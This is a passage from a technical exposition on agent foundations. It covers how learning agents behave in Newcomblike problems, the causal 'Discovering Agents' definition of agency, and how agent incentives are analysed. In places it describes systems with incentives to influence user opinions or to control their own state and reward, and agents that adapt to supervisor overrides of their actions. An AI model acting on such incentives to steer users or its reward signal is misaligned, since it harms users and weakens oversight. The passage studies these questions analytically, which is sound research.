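A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to a city drawn from the agent's policy. The agent earns 10 if they are in different cities and 0 otherwise. If it goes to Damascus with probability $p$, it earns $20p(1-p)$ on average, which is highest at $p=1/2$. The policy $p=1/2$ is also the only strongly ratifiable one, since at any other $p$ the less likely city is safer.

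An ε-greedy agent takes the action it currently rates best and explores with a small probability that shrinks over time, so it never mixes its actions evenly and cannot converge here. A softmax agent can mix, because it chooses better-rated actions with higher probability. In simulations of a variant whose best policy goes to Aleppo two thirds of the time, the softmax agent converged reliably if its randomness decreased slowly enough.

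Every Newcomblike process that responds continuously to the policy has a strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may not find it. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions where the only strongly ratifiable policy chooses each action with equal probability. Whenever a softmax agent gets close to this policy, learning moves it away again, and they prove that the agent's policy almost surely never converges.

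Even the long-run frequencies of actions may fail to converge. A suspected example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, with a reward of 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. In simulations, ε-greedy agents kept cycling through the three actions in ever longer periods, but nobody has proved that the cycling continues forever.

An agent could avoid this failure by learning the value of whole policies instead of actions, since the best policy in Newcomb's problem earns more when the agent tries it. Bell and colleagues think this could work in principle but are unsure how practical it is. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) finds a similar contrast when a supervisor overrides actions in a way that depends on the policy. Q-learning converges to what would be best without the overrides, while methods that directly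 maximise total reward adapt to them.

### A causal definition of an agent

To draw an influence diagram, someone must specify which variables are decisions and which are utilities. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose identifying these variables by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

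Their example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that tries to go right therefore finds the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$, and one that tries to go left finds it with probability 0.3. If someone instead puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change tries to go left.

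To represent this, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a second node for its mechanism, the function that computes it. Causal models usually assume that changing one mechanism does not change the others, but here the mechanisms for the ice and the cheese have arrows into the mechanism for the mouse's choice. One finds such arrows by changing one mechanism, holding all the others except the mouse's fixed, and observing whether the mouse's behaviour changes.

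Further experiments distinguish goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, so position is only a means. The mouse still responds to the cheese mechanism when getting cheese has no later effects, so getting cheese is a utility. The mouse's choice is a decision because the mouse stops adapting once the choice has no effects. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can impose any deterministic mechanism.

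The mouse must also be able to learn of each change, for example because it lasts over many trials. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes a related point about personal AI assistants. An incentive that does not enter an agent's decision problem does not affect its behaviour, however one describes it, so the paper measures whether behaviour changes after an incentive is installed.

By this definition, a trained policy with fixed parameters is generally not an agent, because it would behave the same way even if its actions had different effects. The policy and its training process together are an agent, because retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. Likewise, a thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its designers. The classification also depends on which variables the model includes. If the true utility is missing, the procedure labels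 its direct causes as utilities.

The mechanism nodes show a weakness in the earlier graphical analysis. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that no path runs through the user's changed opinions. But suppose the designers fit that model to clicks from users whom earlier recommendations had already influenced. A change in how opinions respond to posts would then change the predictions, and so the recommender's policy. *Agent Incentives* warns against fitting the model to such clicks, but its diagram is the same whether or not the designers do so. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical criterion is reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism.

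A causal diagram can also mislead if it marks the wrong variables as decisions. In an actor-critic algorithm, the critic predicts rewards and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. If the diagram treats only the critic as an agent, it shows no incentive to control the state or the reward, even though the whole system works to influence both. The experimental procedure correctly finds two agents, but the incentive criterion covers only one. Merging the actor and critic into a single decision makes the incentive visible again.

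The procedure wrongly merges two agents that share the same utility into one. It can also miss an agent whose choice affects its reward only through other agents' responses to its policy. Suppose one agent's choice affects only a second agent's reward, while the second agent's choice affects both rewards. The first agent's policy may still affect its own reward by changing the second agent's policy. The assumptions exclude agents that take advantage of this, and the procedure labels the first agent's choice as a chance variable.
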